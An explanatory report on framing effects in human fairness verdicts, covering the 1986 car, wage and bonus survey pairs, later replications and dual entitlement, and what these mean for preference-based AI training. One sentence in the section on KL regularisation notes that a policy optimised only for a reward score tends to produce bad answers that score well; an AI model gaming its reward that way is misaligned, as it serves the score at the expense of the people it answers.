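# Framing effects in human fairness judgments and what they mean for training AI on human feedback

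## What are fairness judgments, frames and training from human feedback?

A popular car is in short supply, and a dealer raises its price by $200. In one description, the dealer used to sell the car at list price and now charges $200 above it. In another, the dealer used to sell the car at a $200 discount and now charges list price. The buyer pays $200 more than before in both cases, but people are more likely to call the increase unfair when given the first description. Companies that build AI systems train them partly on human judgments, which they treat as evidence of what people value. If people's judgment of the dealer depends on the wording, it is unclear which value, if any, a system should learn from it.

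### Fairness judgments and frames

A fairness judgment is a person's verdict on whether someone, such as a firm setting a price, rent or wage, acted fairly. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) put the car example to members of the public by telephone. Interviewers read out a short scenario and asked respondents to rate the firm's action as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. The study was purely descriptive, so "fair" means only that a substantial majority of the population studied thinks the action is fair. A developer who trains an AI system on such verdicts goes beyond description, because the system will then give advice or make decisions in line with them.

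This report uses "frame" to mean one of several ways of describing the same act and outcome, since the description is the part an experimenter can vary. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, used the word a little differently, for the decision-maker's own conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies in a choice. In their account, that conception depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the person's norms, habits and character. Two people can therefore read the same sentence and understand what happened differently.

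A framing effect occurs when a change of frame changes people's verdicts even though the facts described stay the same. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programs against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One program had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. Of the students who read that the certain program would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it. Only 22 percent chose it in a second group, which read that 400 people would die under that program.

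Two descriptions are economically equivalent if they leave every party with the same money or purchasing power. Purchasing power matters for wages because a pay freeze in a year of 5 percent inflation leaves a worker able to buy about as much as a 5 percent pay cut in a year of stable prices. In the car example, equivalence depends on the list prices. If the list price is $20,000 in the first description and $20,200 in the second, buyers paid $20,000 before and pay $20,200 now in both, and only the list price differs. If the list price is $20,000 in both, the increase is still $200 each time, but the second buyer ends up paying $200 less than the first. The survey question included no list price, so it specifies the size of the change but not the final price. Even if two acts have the same effect on everyone's money, they may still differ morally.

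### Invariance, reference points and loss aversion

A framing effect violates what decision theory calls the principle of invariance, which requires that different representations of the same choice problem yield the same preference. Applied to fairness, it requires that equivalent descriptions of an act get the same verdict. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) ranks invariance as the most compelling of the main assumptions behind the standard theory of rational choice. Theorists had proposed dropping several of the other assumptions, but invariance seemed so basic that most of them never wrote it down as an axiom.

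Their formulation of invariance applies only to descriptions that the decision-maker, "upon reflection," would regard as descriptions of the same problem. The test is therefore the person's own considered view, and an economist's accounts can only be evidence about that view. Someone who gives different verdicts on adding a surcharge and ending a discount violates invariance if, after thinking it over, they see no moral difference between the two, but not if they still see one.

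Reflection does not always make people's answers consistent. Tversky and Kahneman sometimes showed the same respondents both versions of the disease problem and discussed the conflict with them. Many wanted to be consistent but also wanted to keep both answers. Tversky and Kahneman compared this to a visual illusion that persists after the viewer has measured the lines. They also describe a study of lung cancer treatments in which one group read survival rates and another read the matching death rates. The difference in wording shifted the choices of experienced physicians at least as much as those of clinic patients.

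Much of the explanation for such results is the reference point, the state that a person treats as neutral and from which they count gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman showed its effect with a pair of money problems. One group imagined being $300 richer and then chose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Another group imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both groups faced the same final positions, either $400 for certain or an even chance of $500 or $300. The starting point suggested by the problem changed people's choices, with 72 percent taking the certain option in the first group and 36 percent in the second.

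Loss aversion is the tendency to respond more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. Let v(x) be the value a person places on a gain or loss of x dollars from the reference point, with v(0) = 0. A buyer who takes the list price as the reference point sees the surcharge as a move from 0 to a loss of $200, which lowers value by −v(−200). The same buyer sees the end of the discount as a move from a gain of $200 back to 0, which lowers value by v(200). Loss aversion means that −v(−200) is larger than v(200), so the buyer responds more strongly to the surcharge even though the dollar amounts are equal. Sellers seem to have understood this for a long time. Tversky and Kahneman mention that the credit card lobby was said to insist on calling any gap between cash and card prices a cash discount rather than a credit surcharge.

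The argument depends on where the buyer puts the reference point. A buyer who regards the discounted price as normal would also count its withdrawal as a loss, and should feel the same about both descriptions. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that the discount version allows either reading. Loss aversion also describes only how bad the increase feels to the buyer. Concluding that the dealer acted unfairly requires a further rule about what buyers and sellers are entitled to, which Kahneman and colleagues call dual entitlement.

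### How training on human judgments works

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It can then plausibly continue a document, but it is not an assistant until developers train it further in a second phase, called post-training. Some post-training tasks, such as mathematics or code, have answers that a program can check, but a question like whether the dealer acted fairly does not. Lambert says in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on post-training, that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer.

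Preference-based training uses human judgments of which output is better to train a model. The classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

1. **Comparison.** Annotators, the people whose ratings train the system, see a prompt and two candidate answers and indicate which is better. The form of the question varies. Some interfaces allow a tie, while an early one for Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale with no middle and so forced a direction. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the response to a bare label, with one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected".
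2. **Reward model.** Developers fit a second model to these labels. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward, which is higher for answers that annotators tend to choose.
3. **Policy training.** The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, produces answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

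The second step needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose a user asks whether the dealer acted fairly. Answer A is that the increase was unfair, and answer B is that it was acceptable. If the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that an annotator chooses A. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 2 would give about 0.88. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the gap. To fit the scores, the developer adjusts them until the observed choices are as probable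 as possible. If 75 of 100 annotators chose A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 75/25, or about 1.1.

The third step can turn that moderate majority into near unanimity. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a policy optimised only for the score tends to produce bad answers that score well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this penalty, called KL regularisation, as a standard part of the method. If the penalty has strength β and the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the optimal policy's odds of A over B are exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). With β = 1 the policy reproduces the annotators' odds of 3 to 1. With β = 0.5 the odds are 9 to 1, and with β = 0.1 they are 59,049 to 1. Under a weak penalty, the policy therefore gives the majority's answer almost every time, whether the majority is moderate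 or large.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods take gradient steps directly on the preference data (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but scores each answer by how much more or less probable it is under the policy than under the starting model.

### Where people still supply the judgments

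By 2026 this pipeline is one part of a larger process. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a model compares the answers, and written principles that describe how the system should behave. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against such principles, combines the two. Developers increasingly use rubrics as well, which are lists of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an answer. Answers about fairness can't be verified automatically, and *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares preferences with rubrics, names them as the dominant forms of supervision in areas like this.

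AI developers still use human comparisons in post-training. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, write that post-training now often includes synthetic data generated from specifications or constitutions, and that human feedback "continues to play a central role". In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The card also describes post-training as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, so the paid comparisons and the written principles are part of the same process. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, though this data could reflect the choices of people, models or both.

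It is much harder to say how much of a finished model's behaviour comes from each source. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and that there is little transparency about the process. A flaw in human verdicts could therefore affect one company's model much more than another's, and outsiders would struggle to tell which model was more affected.

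### The assumption under test

Training from human feedback treats an annotator's click as a measurement of preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences, identifies three assumptions behind this measurement: each person has a preference about the answer they see, the task captures it, and pooling recovers the true signal when people disagree. The fairness experiments bear most directly on the first two. In the dealer example, the assumption is that a recorded verdict reflects a value that does not depend on how the question was framed.

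Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the assumption is a reasonable approximation for many tasks, particularly where one answer is clearly better than the other. They also accept that a weak preference can be worth learning from. If an annotator picks A over B in three contexts out of four, the Bradley–Terry model can represent that as a modest gap in scores. Their objection concerns variation that follows surface features such as wording or order of presentation. The formula treats an annotator's departures from the more likely choice as chance. But a frame that makes most people harsher on the dealer shifts many verdicts in the same direction, and r(A) − r(B) does not separate this shift from a real difference in value.

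Lambert goes further, arguing that RLHF relies on the classical theorem that lets a single utility number represent a person's preferences, and that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold, partly because preferences are "context- and framing-dependent". This is probably too strong an objection to RLHF as a whole, because a score can usefully predict choices without being anyone's utility. But it is a serious worry for moral judgments about prices and wages. Researchers can test it by describing the same price increase in two ways, each to a comparable group of people, and checking whether the same share call it unfair.

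## How do fairness verdicts change when the same outcome is described differently?

Between May 1984 and July 1985, Kahneman and colleagues asked residents of Toronto and Vancouver to judge whether firms' actions were fair. Three pairs of scenarios described equal or nearly equal changes in money in two different ways. In each pair, the share of respondents who called the firm's action unfair was 29 to 41 percentage points higher under one description than under the other.

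### The 1986 telephone surveys

The interviewers called randomly selected adults in the evening and spoke to equal numbers of men and women. Each interview took about ten minutes and included at most five questions about fairness. The published results combine the four possible answers into two categories, counting "completely fair" and "acceptable" as acceptable, and "unfair" and "very unfair" as unfair. The published percentages therefore would not change if a new description moved someone from "unfair" to "very unfair".

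The researchers never asked the same person about both versions of a scenario. Someone asked about the dealer who added a surcharge was not asked about the dealer who ended a discount, so they had no earlier answer to stay consistent with.

In the three pairs below, Kahneman and colleagues meant to hold the substance fixed, and they describe the results as cases where "form appears to overwhelm substance". Some other pairs in the surveys changed a fact about the case, such as whether the firm was making or losing money, so different verdicts on those are not framing effects.

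### Three pairs of descriptions

In the inflation pair, a company is making a small profit in a community with a recession, substantial unemployment and many people who want to work for the company. In one version, there is no inflation and the company cuts wages and salaries by 7 percent. Of 125 respondents, 62 percent called this unfair. In the other version, inflation is 12 percent and the company raises salaries by only 5 percent. Of 129 respondents, 22 percent called this unfair.

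The two changes in purchasing power are close but not identical. Without inflation, a 7 percent pay cut reduces what a worker can buy by 7 percent. If pay rises by 5 percent while prices rise by 12 percent, the worker can buy 1.05/1.12 = 0.9375 of what they could buy before, which is a fall of 6.25 percent. A worker whose pay used to buy $100 worth of goods can buy $93 worth after the cut and $93.75 worth after the raise. (A raise of about 4.2 percent would have made the two versions match exactly.)

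A difference of 75 cents in every $100 is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 percentage points, because respondents in the same surveys were not very sensitive to amounts. When Kahneman and colleagues asked about a grocery chain that charged more in a town where it had no competitors, the answers did not differ significantly between premiums of 5, 10 and 15 percent. They attribute the result for the inflation pair to money illusion, the tendency to judge a sum by its face amount rather than by what it will buy.

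The car pair uses the dealer example, in which customers must wait two months for delivery. Of the 130 respondents who heard about the $200 surcharge, 71 percent called the dealer's action unfair, compared with 42 percent of the 123 who heard about the end of the $200 discount. Kahneman and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 20.91 for this difference. If the wording had no effect, samples of this size would produce a gap at least this large only about five times in a million.

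In the bonus pair, a small company's business has stopped growing, and its workers earn about the average income for the community. In one version, the owners cut wages by 10 percent for the next year, which 61 percent of 100 respondents called unfair. In the other, the owners eliminate for the year a 10 percent bonus that workers had been getting annually, which only 20 percent of 98 respondents called unfair. Workers again lose nearly the same share of their income in both versions, about 9.1 percent in the second if the bonus was 10 percent of base pay.

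The table below puts the results side by side. The 95 percent intervals follow from the published percentages and sample sizes.

| Pair | Harsher verdict | Milder verdict | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 7% pay cut, no inflation: 62% unfair | 5% raise, 12% inflation: 22% unfair | 40 (29 to 51) |
| Car | $200 above list price: 71% unfair | End of a $200 discount: 42% unfair | 29 (17 to 41) |
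| Bonus | 10% wage cut: 61% unfair | Loss of a 10% bonus: 20% unfair | 41 (29 to 53) |

The majority changes sides in all three pairs. For example, most respondents called the wage cut unfair, while most accepted the loss of the bonus. About four in five respondents accepted the below-inflation raise and the lost bonus, but only 58 percent accepted the end of the car discount. A developer who kept only the majority verdict would still record opposite labels for the two versions of each pair.

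### What group percentages reveal about individuals

If the two groups of respondents are alike, the surveys show the average effect of the wording. They can't show how a particular person would have answered the other version, because each respondent heard only one. Random selection makes it reasonable to assume the groups are alike in the Canadian surveys, apart from chance differences, which the intervals allow for.

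The percentages also put a limit on how many people would change their verdict. For the car pair, let

- u be the share of people who would call both versions unfair,
- s the share who would call only the surcharge unfair,
- d the share who would call only the end of the discount unfair, and
- a the share who would accept both.

The first group's answers give u + s = 0.71, and the second group's give u + d = 0.42, so s − d = 0.29. The share of people who would change their verdict is s + d, which is at least s − d. Therefore, at least 29 percent of people would judge the dealer differently under the two descriptions. The same reasoning gives at least 40 percent for the inflation pair and 41 percent for the bonus pair. These are sample estimates, and the true minimum for the car pair could plausibly be as low as 17 percent.

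The true share could also be much higher than the minimum. The car percentages are compatible with as many as 87 percent of people changing their verdict, if 58 percent would condemn only the surcharge and 29 percent only the end of the discount. But it is difficult to see why more than a quarter of people would find the end of a discount unfair and a surcharge acceptable. If nobody does, the true share is exactly the minimum of 29 percent, and the other 71 percent judge both versions the same way, with 42 percent condemning both and 29 percent accepting both.

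Verdicts may be partly random, though the analysis so far assumes that a person would give the same one every time. Suppose every respondent had a 71 percent chance of condemning the surcharge and, independently, a 42 percent chance of condemning the end of the discount. The surveys would have come out the same. Then 53 percent of people would give different verdicts on the two versions, but much of this would have nothing to do with the frame, since 41 percent would contradict themselves if asked twice about the surcharge. But random inconsistency does not push a whole group in one direction, so it cannot account for the 29-point difference between the groups.

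A between-subjects design, in which different people judge different versions, is good at capturing reactions that people haven't tried to reconcile, but it doesn't show what they would do if they noticed that those reactions conflicted.

### Repeating the bonus pair in Switzerland and China

Kahneman and colleagues expected their general conclusions to hold in other societies but thought the detailed rules might vary. *A study of fairness judgments in China, Switzerland and Canada* (Gao, 2009) repeated fourteen of their questions, including the bonus pair. The Chinese versions went through repeated translation and back-translation. As in Canada, each person saw only one version of a pair.

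The samples were drawn less carefully than the Canadian ones. Gao recruited 180 students from two universities in northern China and 180 other Chinese adults resting in shopping streets or travelling by train. The 202 Swiss respondents were mostly train passengers, with some students and staff from two universities.

| Sample | Wage cut unfair | Loss of bonus unfair | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
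| Canada, 1984–85 | 61% | 20% | 41 |
| Switzerland, 2008 | 68% | 24% | 44 |
| China, non-students | 44% | 22% | 22 |
| China, students | 36% | 16% | 20 |

The framing effect was statistically significant in all three new samples. The Swiss result was very close to the Canadian one, despite the gap of more than twenty years. The effect in China was about half as large, almost entirely because Chinese respondents were much more willing than Canadians to accept the wage cut. Between 16 and 24 percent of every sample objected to losing the bonus, with no significant differences among the samples.

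In both Chinese samples, a majority accepted both the wage cut and the loss of the bonus, so a majority vote would have given the two versions the same label, even though at least a fifth of respondents would have changed their verdict. In Canada and Switzerland, the majority verdict reversed between the two versions.

Gao attributes the contrast to culture, particularly greater acceptance in China of decisions by people in power. This is possible, but random telephone sampling in the 1980s also reaches a different set of people from approaching shoppers and train passengers two decades later. Gao also recognises that people may answer such questions by saying what firms usually do, not what they ought to do. In that case, the contrast could reflect different business practices in the two countries.

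The two groups within each country may also not have been closely matched. In Switzerland, 84 percent of those who judged the wage cut were train passengers, against 74 percent of those who judged the loss of the bonus. That ten-point difference could shift their verdicts by at most ten points, so it can't explain the 44-point gap between them. A more serious weakness is that the questions came in two fixed sets. Everyone who judged the wage cut also judged a profitable firm that cut wages and a shop owner who cut an employee's pay because other workers had become cheaper. Respondents who judged the loss of the bonus saw milder versions of both, and irritation at one employer could have affected verdicts on another.

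The wording of the answers raises another doubt, which also applies to the Canadian surveys. Gao mentions the view that "acceptable" belongs to a different category from the other three answers, and suggests testing a scale with "fair" in its place. People can accept a wage cut without thinking it fair, so the choice of word may also affect how many responses count as fair or unfair.

### The inflation and car pairs

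Direct replications of the other two pairs, which would put the same questions to new people, are hard to find. Neither pair is among Gao's fourteen questions or in the best-known large replication in this area, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*. In that paper, Li and Feldman tested 17 problems from a 1999 review by Richard Thaler, one of the three researchers behind the Canadian surveys. The review covers mental accounting, the habit of sorting money into separate categories and evaluating each one on its own. Li and Feldman recruited 1,007 Americans online, and about 500 of them answered each problem. Eleven problems replicated, three gave mixed results and three did not replicate.

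This was a registered report, so reviewers accepted the plan before the study began. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which organised the review, confirms that none of the data existed at that point. The results are therefore good evidence that many effects involving reference points are real and that some published ones are less reliable than they seemed. But the 17 problems include none of the three fairness pairs. In the closest problem, people say what price they would ask when reselling a ticket to a friend or a stranger, but the ticket's cost and the buyer's identity change along with the wording. Li and Feldman also note that when they started, nobody had published an independent, preregistered and sufficiently large direct replication of Thaler's own work.

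There is some indirect evidence that the inflation pair would replicate. FORRT's *Money Illusion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that in 2021 Ziano and colleagues successfully repeated a well-known 1997 study of money illusion. On a question about how people assess incomes, the strength of the effect was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26 in the original. (The car pair works out at about 0.29 on the same scale.) This doesn't establish that the inflation pair would replicate, because a person can be confused about who is better off without changing their mind about whether an employer acted fairly.

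A Dutch survey comes closer to the contrast in the car pair. In *Does everyone have a price?*, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) asked a representative sample of 1,233 adults about online stores that charge different customers different prices for the same product. More than 80 percent considered this unacceptable to some extent. When a later question described a store that gives some customers a discount based on their online behaviour, the figure was around 65 percent. It made little difference whether the discount would go to the respondent or to others, so simple self-interest does not seem to explain the lower figure.

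The shift of at least 15 points is in the expected direction, but it is smaller than in Canada, and most people stayed opposed. One possible reason is that the same respondents answered both questions, and some may have tried to be consistent. Another is that the discount question mentioned the store's use of people's browsing history, which many might dislike however the price was worded. Because the two questions differed in more than framing, the smaller shift does not show that the car pair failed to replicate.

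### How far other verdicts travel

Other questions from the Canadian surveys have been repeated more often in other countries. In Canada, 75 percent of respondents accepted a rent increase by a landlord whose costs had gone up, even though the tenant would have to move. The figure was 78 percent in Switzerland and among Chinese non-students, and 76 percent among Chinese students. In a later telephone survey in the United States, it was 72 percent. Gao also cites surveys from the early 1990s in Germany, Switzerland, the Soviet Union and the United States, which found broadly similar objections to raising prices when demand suddenly exceeds supply.

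Some verdicts differed widely between countries. When a store auctioned its last popular doll to the highest bidder just before Christmas, 74 percent of the Canadians called it unfair. In Gao's surveys, only 32 percent of the Swiss, 36 percent of the Chinese non-students and 34 percent of the students did. The Swiss and Canadian samples agreed closely about the wage cut, so a general difference in strictness cannot explain their disagreement about the auction. Wang, Rieger and colleagues also found substantial differences in perceived price fairness among respondents in Germany, Estonia, China, Taiwan, Vietnam and Japan.

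These comparisons measure how much people disapprove, while a framing effect is the difference in disapproval between two descriptions of the same outcome. The bonus pair suggests that the direction of this difference is more stable across countries than its size. Because only one of the three pairs has been tested this way, it would be rash to assume that a new country would show a 40-point shift. None of these samples singles out economists, so they can't show whether people trained to think in terms of real wages and final prices would be more consistent.

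### Hypothetical answers and real stakes

People surveyed by telephone lose nothing by condemning an imaginary dealer. If their answers were mostly careless, or meant to please the interviewer, framing effects might disappear once the answers had consequences.

People sometimes pay to act on their views about fairness. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which most participants were willing to give up $2 rather than accept an unfair division of $10. In another, students could split $10 evenly with a stranger who had treated someone else fairly, or split $12 evenly with a stranger who had not. About three-quarters chose the fair stranger, which cost them $1 each. Neither experiment varied how the division was described.

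*Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of hypothetical and real fairness decisions. The researchers showed 1,602 American adults pairs of workers, described by gender, age, education, parents' education, working hours and earnings. Respondents used a slider to divide each pair's total earnings between the two workers. For one group, everything was hypothetical. The other group was told that one of the workers was real and that one randomly selected respondent's choice would determine this worker's earnings for a month. The researchers had actually hired this worker, who would receive $500 plus whatever the selected respondent assigned, up to a total of $5,700.

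The differences in how the two groups divided the money were small and statistically insignificant, both overall and within subgroups of the population. Each respondent had only a small chance of deciding the outcome, so the stakes, though high for the worker, were not especially vivid to the person moving the slider. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that people answer hypothetical fairness questions much less carefully than real ones.

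Hufe and Weishaar also repeated some of the tasks with the same people a week later. The correlation between a person's first and second answers averaged 0.56, which is typical for survey measures of preferences, and was slightly higher in the group with real stakes. So when people answer two versions of a question inconsistently, some of that inconsistency would have arisen even if the wording had stayed the same.

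Respondents in their experiment divided earnings between two workers rather than judging a firm that had changed its terms. The description of each case stayed fixed, so the experiment did not test a framing effect. It supports using hypothetical questions in fairness research generally, but it does not show whether the car pair would produce the same gap if a real buyer stood to lose $200.

Presentation seems to affect fairness decisions even when money is involved. *How Monetary Stakes Reframe Fairness Perceptions*, a summary of an experiment by Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan (2026), reports that people judged the fairness of income redistribution differently when real monetary values replaced abstract tokens. This need not conflict with Hufe and Weishaar's finding. Their two groups both dealt in dollar amounts and differed in whether a choice could affect someone, whereas Chugunova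 and Luhan changed the currency.

Exley and Kessler studied how people divide earnings that come in more than one unit, such as small tokens worth 1 cent and large tokens worth 2 cents. Participants frequently equalised the number of small tokens, or of large ones, instead of total earnings. They behaved similarly when payoffs combined time and money, and were more likely to equalise the time than the money. If one person already has more large tokens, splitting the small ones equally leaves that person with more money, a difference anyone could see by converting the tokens into cents.

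## Why do the verdicts change?

Kahneman and colleagues explain the framing effects with dual entitlement, the rule they also use to explain their other survey results. Under this rule, customers, tenants and workers are entitled to the terms they are used to, and a firm is entitled to its usual profit. A firm may not increase its profit by taking away what the other side is entitled to. But it may protect its usual profit when something threatens it, even if the other side bears the whole cost. Wording matters because it can change which terms people regard as usual.

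### Dual entitlement as a procedure

To apply the rule, a person first settles on a reference transaction, the earlier or usual terms they measure gains and losses against. For an existing customer or worker, this is normally the most recent price or wage, unless it was explicitly temporary. For a new one, it is the going market rate.

In one scenario, a photocopying shop pays its only employee $9 an hour. A factory closes, unemployment rises, and similar shops start hiring reliable workers for $7. When the owner cut the employee's wage to $7, 83 percent of respondents called it unfair. When the employee left and the owner paid a replacement $7, only 27 percent called that unfair. The replacement had never earned $9 there, so the lower wage was not a pay cut for them.

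People judge fairness against reference terms because those terms are normal, whether or not they are just. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people can come to accept terms they first thought unfair, and then judge later changes against them.

The second step is to work out each side's gain or loss. If a price moves from p₀ to p₁ while the firm's cost per item moves from c₀ to c₁, then

customer's outcome = p₀ − p₁

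firm's outcome = (p₁ − p₀) − (c₁ − c₀).

The last step is to ask whether the firm gains by imposing a loss on the customer. Suppose a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Its costs have not changed, so the customer loses $5 and the store gains $5. Of 107 respondents, 82 percent called this unfair. If the wholesale price had also risen by $5, the customer would still lose $5, but the store would gain nothing, so the rule would allow the increase.

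### How well the rule fits the other questions

Most of the other 1986 questions change a fact about the case, such as the firm's costs, so they test the rule without relying on framing effects. The table shows the accounting for seven cases, including the shovel case.

| What the firm does | Customer or worker | Firm | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises shovel price by $5 after a storm | −$5 | +$5 | 82% |
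| Passes on a 30-cent rise in the wholesale price of lettuce | −30 cents | 0 | 21% |
| Raises the price of peanut butter already in stock when the wholesale price rises | Loss | Gain | 79% |
| Cuts wages by 5% while making money | Loss | Gain | 77% |
| Cuts wages by 5% while losing money | Loss | Smaller loss | 32% |
| Keeps table price the same when costs fall by $20 | 0 | +$20 | 47% |
| Cuts table price by $20 when costs fall by $40 | +$20 | +$20 | 21% |

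The first five rows fit well. Most people objected when the firm gained at someone else's expense, but most accepted the same kind of loss when the firm was only protecting itself. The two wage cuts are especially informative because only the firm's finances differ. In both cases, workers in an area with severe unemployment lose 5 percent. In the peanut butter case, respondents seem to have counted only what the grocer originally paid for the jars, even though replacing them will cost more.

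Dual entitlement explains the verdicts about the tables less well. It allows the factory to hold its price at $200 and keep the savings, because customers lose nothing. Yet 47 percent of respondents called this unfair, and only 21 percent objected when customers got half of a larger saving. Many people seem to want firms to share good fortune, which the rule doesn't require.

The rule also explains why the share of respondents who called the Christmas doll auction unfair fell from 74 to 21 percent when the proceeds were to go to UNICEF. The winning bidder might pay just as much, but the store no longer gains from the competition among buyers.

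The grocery chain question also fits the rule. The size of the local premium made no significant difference to the answers, and even at 5 percent, 76 percent of respondents called it unfair. We would expect this if people check only whether the firm gains and the customer loses, but it is harder to explain if disapproval grows with the loss. However, each respondent heard only one figure and may have had no sense of whether it was large.

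Later surveys support the distinction between higher costs and higher demand, though the percentages vary a lot. In late 2020, Snir, Levy and colleagues (2024, *Price Gouging or Market Forces?*) asked 904 Americans and 1,043 Israelis about price increases of around 30 percent on goods such as face masks and chicken. Among the Americans, 46 percent rejected an increase that followed a supply shortage, and 56 percent rejected one that followed a rise in demand. Among the Israelis, the figures were 68 and 82 percent. These gaps of 10 and 14 points are much smaller than the one between the lettuce and shovel questions. But the supply scenario may be a weak test, because a shortage can let a seller charge more even if the seller's own costs haven't risen.

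The original shovel result has not replicated everywhere. *Price Gouging in a Pandemic* (Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley, 2021) put the same question to a nationally representative American sample in spring 2020, and fewer than half of respondents called the price increase unfair. People also tolerated moderate increases much more readily if they had just considered large ones. Dual entitlement may describe which increases people find worse, but it can't predict how many people will condemn a particular increase.

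### How wording selects a reference price

In the discount version of the car pair, respondents can treat either the list price or the discounted price as normal. Those who choose the discounted price see the same $200 loss for the buyer and $200 gain for the dealer as in the surcharge version. Those who choose the list price see only the end of a gain for the buyer. They may also see the dealer as ending a $200 loss, if they take its usual profit to be what it earns at list price. According to Kahneman and colleagues, people are more lenient when a firm cancels a gain than when it imposes a loss, and more lenient when it avoids a loss than when it makes a gain. The word "discount" could therefore make respondents more lenient toward the dealer for both reasons.

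A rough calculation shows how many people would have to adopt the list price for this to explain the result. Suppose that respondents who use the discounted price condemn the dealer as often as those who heard about the surcharge, which is 71 percent of the time. Let q be the share who use the list price instead, and x the share of these who still call the increase unfair. The observed 42 percent then requires

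0.42 = 0.71(1 − q) + xq, so q = 0.29 / (0.71 − x).

If no one objects among the respondents who use the list price, x = 0 and q is about 0.41. If they object as often as people objected to the lettuce increase, x = 0.21 and q is 0.58. The explanation therefore works only if around half of respondents treat the list price as normal, which is plausible when the list price is well known.

The other two pairs work in a similar way. People who take last year's pay in dollars as the reference will see a 5 percent raise as a gain, even with 12 percent inflation, and a 7 percent cut as a loss. For the bonus case, the explanation holds only if people take base pay as the reference and treat the bonus as an extra, although the workers had been getting it every year.

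Kahneman and colleagues infer the reference price from the verdicts instead of asking respondents which price seemed normal. This weakens the explanation, because one could explain almost any difference in verdicts between two descriptions afterwards by saying that people must have used different references.

One of their more specific predictions, that people disagree most when more than one reference is available, has mixed support. In the car pair, the discount version split respondents more evenly than the surcharge version, 58 to 42 rather than 29 to 71. But respondents agreed more about the lost bonus, which 80 percent accepted, than about the wage cut, even though total income is an obvious alternative to base pay as a reference. The bonus result fits the prediction only if nearly everyone used base pay, which the surveys did not measure.

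### Costs and markups

A simpler theory is that people want prices to equal cost plus a normal markup. Under both this cost-plus rule and dual entitlement, a grocer may pass on a higher wholesale price. When costs fall, only the cost-plus rule requires the firm to lower its price. The 1986 evidence favours dual entitlement. In an earlier study, the same researchers asked about a supplier whose costs fell by $20 on a table priced at $150. About half of respondents thought it acceptable for the supplier to keep the whole saving, and fewer than a third would have required a $20 price cut.

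Later studies give more support to the cost-plus rule. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat, 2020) reviews several of them. In one, Kalapurakal, Dickson and Urbany asked 189 American business students about a store that sold a rug for $200. The store raised the price to $220 when its cost rose by $20, and then its cost fell back. On a scale from −3 to +3, the students gave an average rating of +2.3 if the store returned to $200 and −0.4 if it stayed at $220. In another, Konow found that the price respondents considered fair for a $150 table dropped to $138 when the factory found a supplier charging $20 less. That is between the $130 that strict cost-plus pricing would give and the $150 that the table would still cost if the factory kept the saving.

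The rug example may exaggerate support for cost-plus pricing. It describes stores as normally charging double their cost and gives the rug's old price as $200, and both details make $200 look normal. Even so, together with the 47 percent who objected in the 1986 table question, these results suggest that many people feel firms have some duty to share savings.

A cost-plus rule can't explain the framing effects by itself, since neither description of the car mentions a change in costs. It could do so if people use the wording to guess what the firm's costs are. Eyster and colleagues build a theory on the assumption that customers dislike high markups but cannot observe costs, so they estimate them from prices and don't adjust their estimates enough. The markup a customer perceives is

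perceived markup = price / perceived cost.

Suppose an item costs a store $10 and sells for $15, a price-to-cost ratio of 1.5. If the cost rises to $12 and the price to $18, the ratio is still 1.5. But a customer who thinks the cost rose only to $11 will calculate 18/11, or about 1.64, and believe the store has become greedier. In the car pair, buyers might also assume the list price covers the dealer's costs plus a normal profit. Charging more than the list price would then suggest an excessive markup, while returning to the list price would not.

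There is good evidence that people misjudge markups. In the surveys by Snir and colleagues, people judged an unexplained price increase almost exactly as harshly as one caused by higher demand, as if they assumed the seller was profiting. *Consumer perceptions of price (un)fairness*, a 2002 article in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports that consumers underestimate inflation, overlook some of a seller's costs and attribute too much of any price difference to profit.

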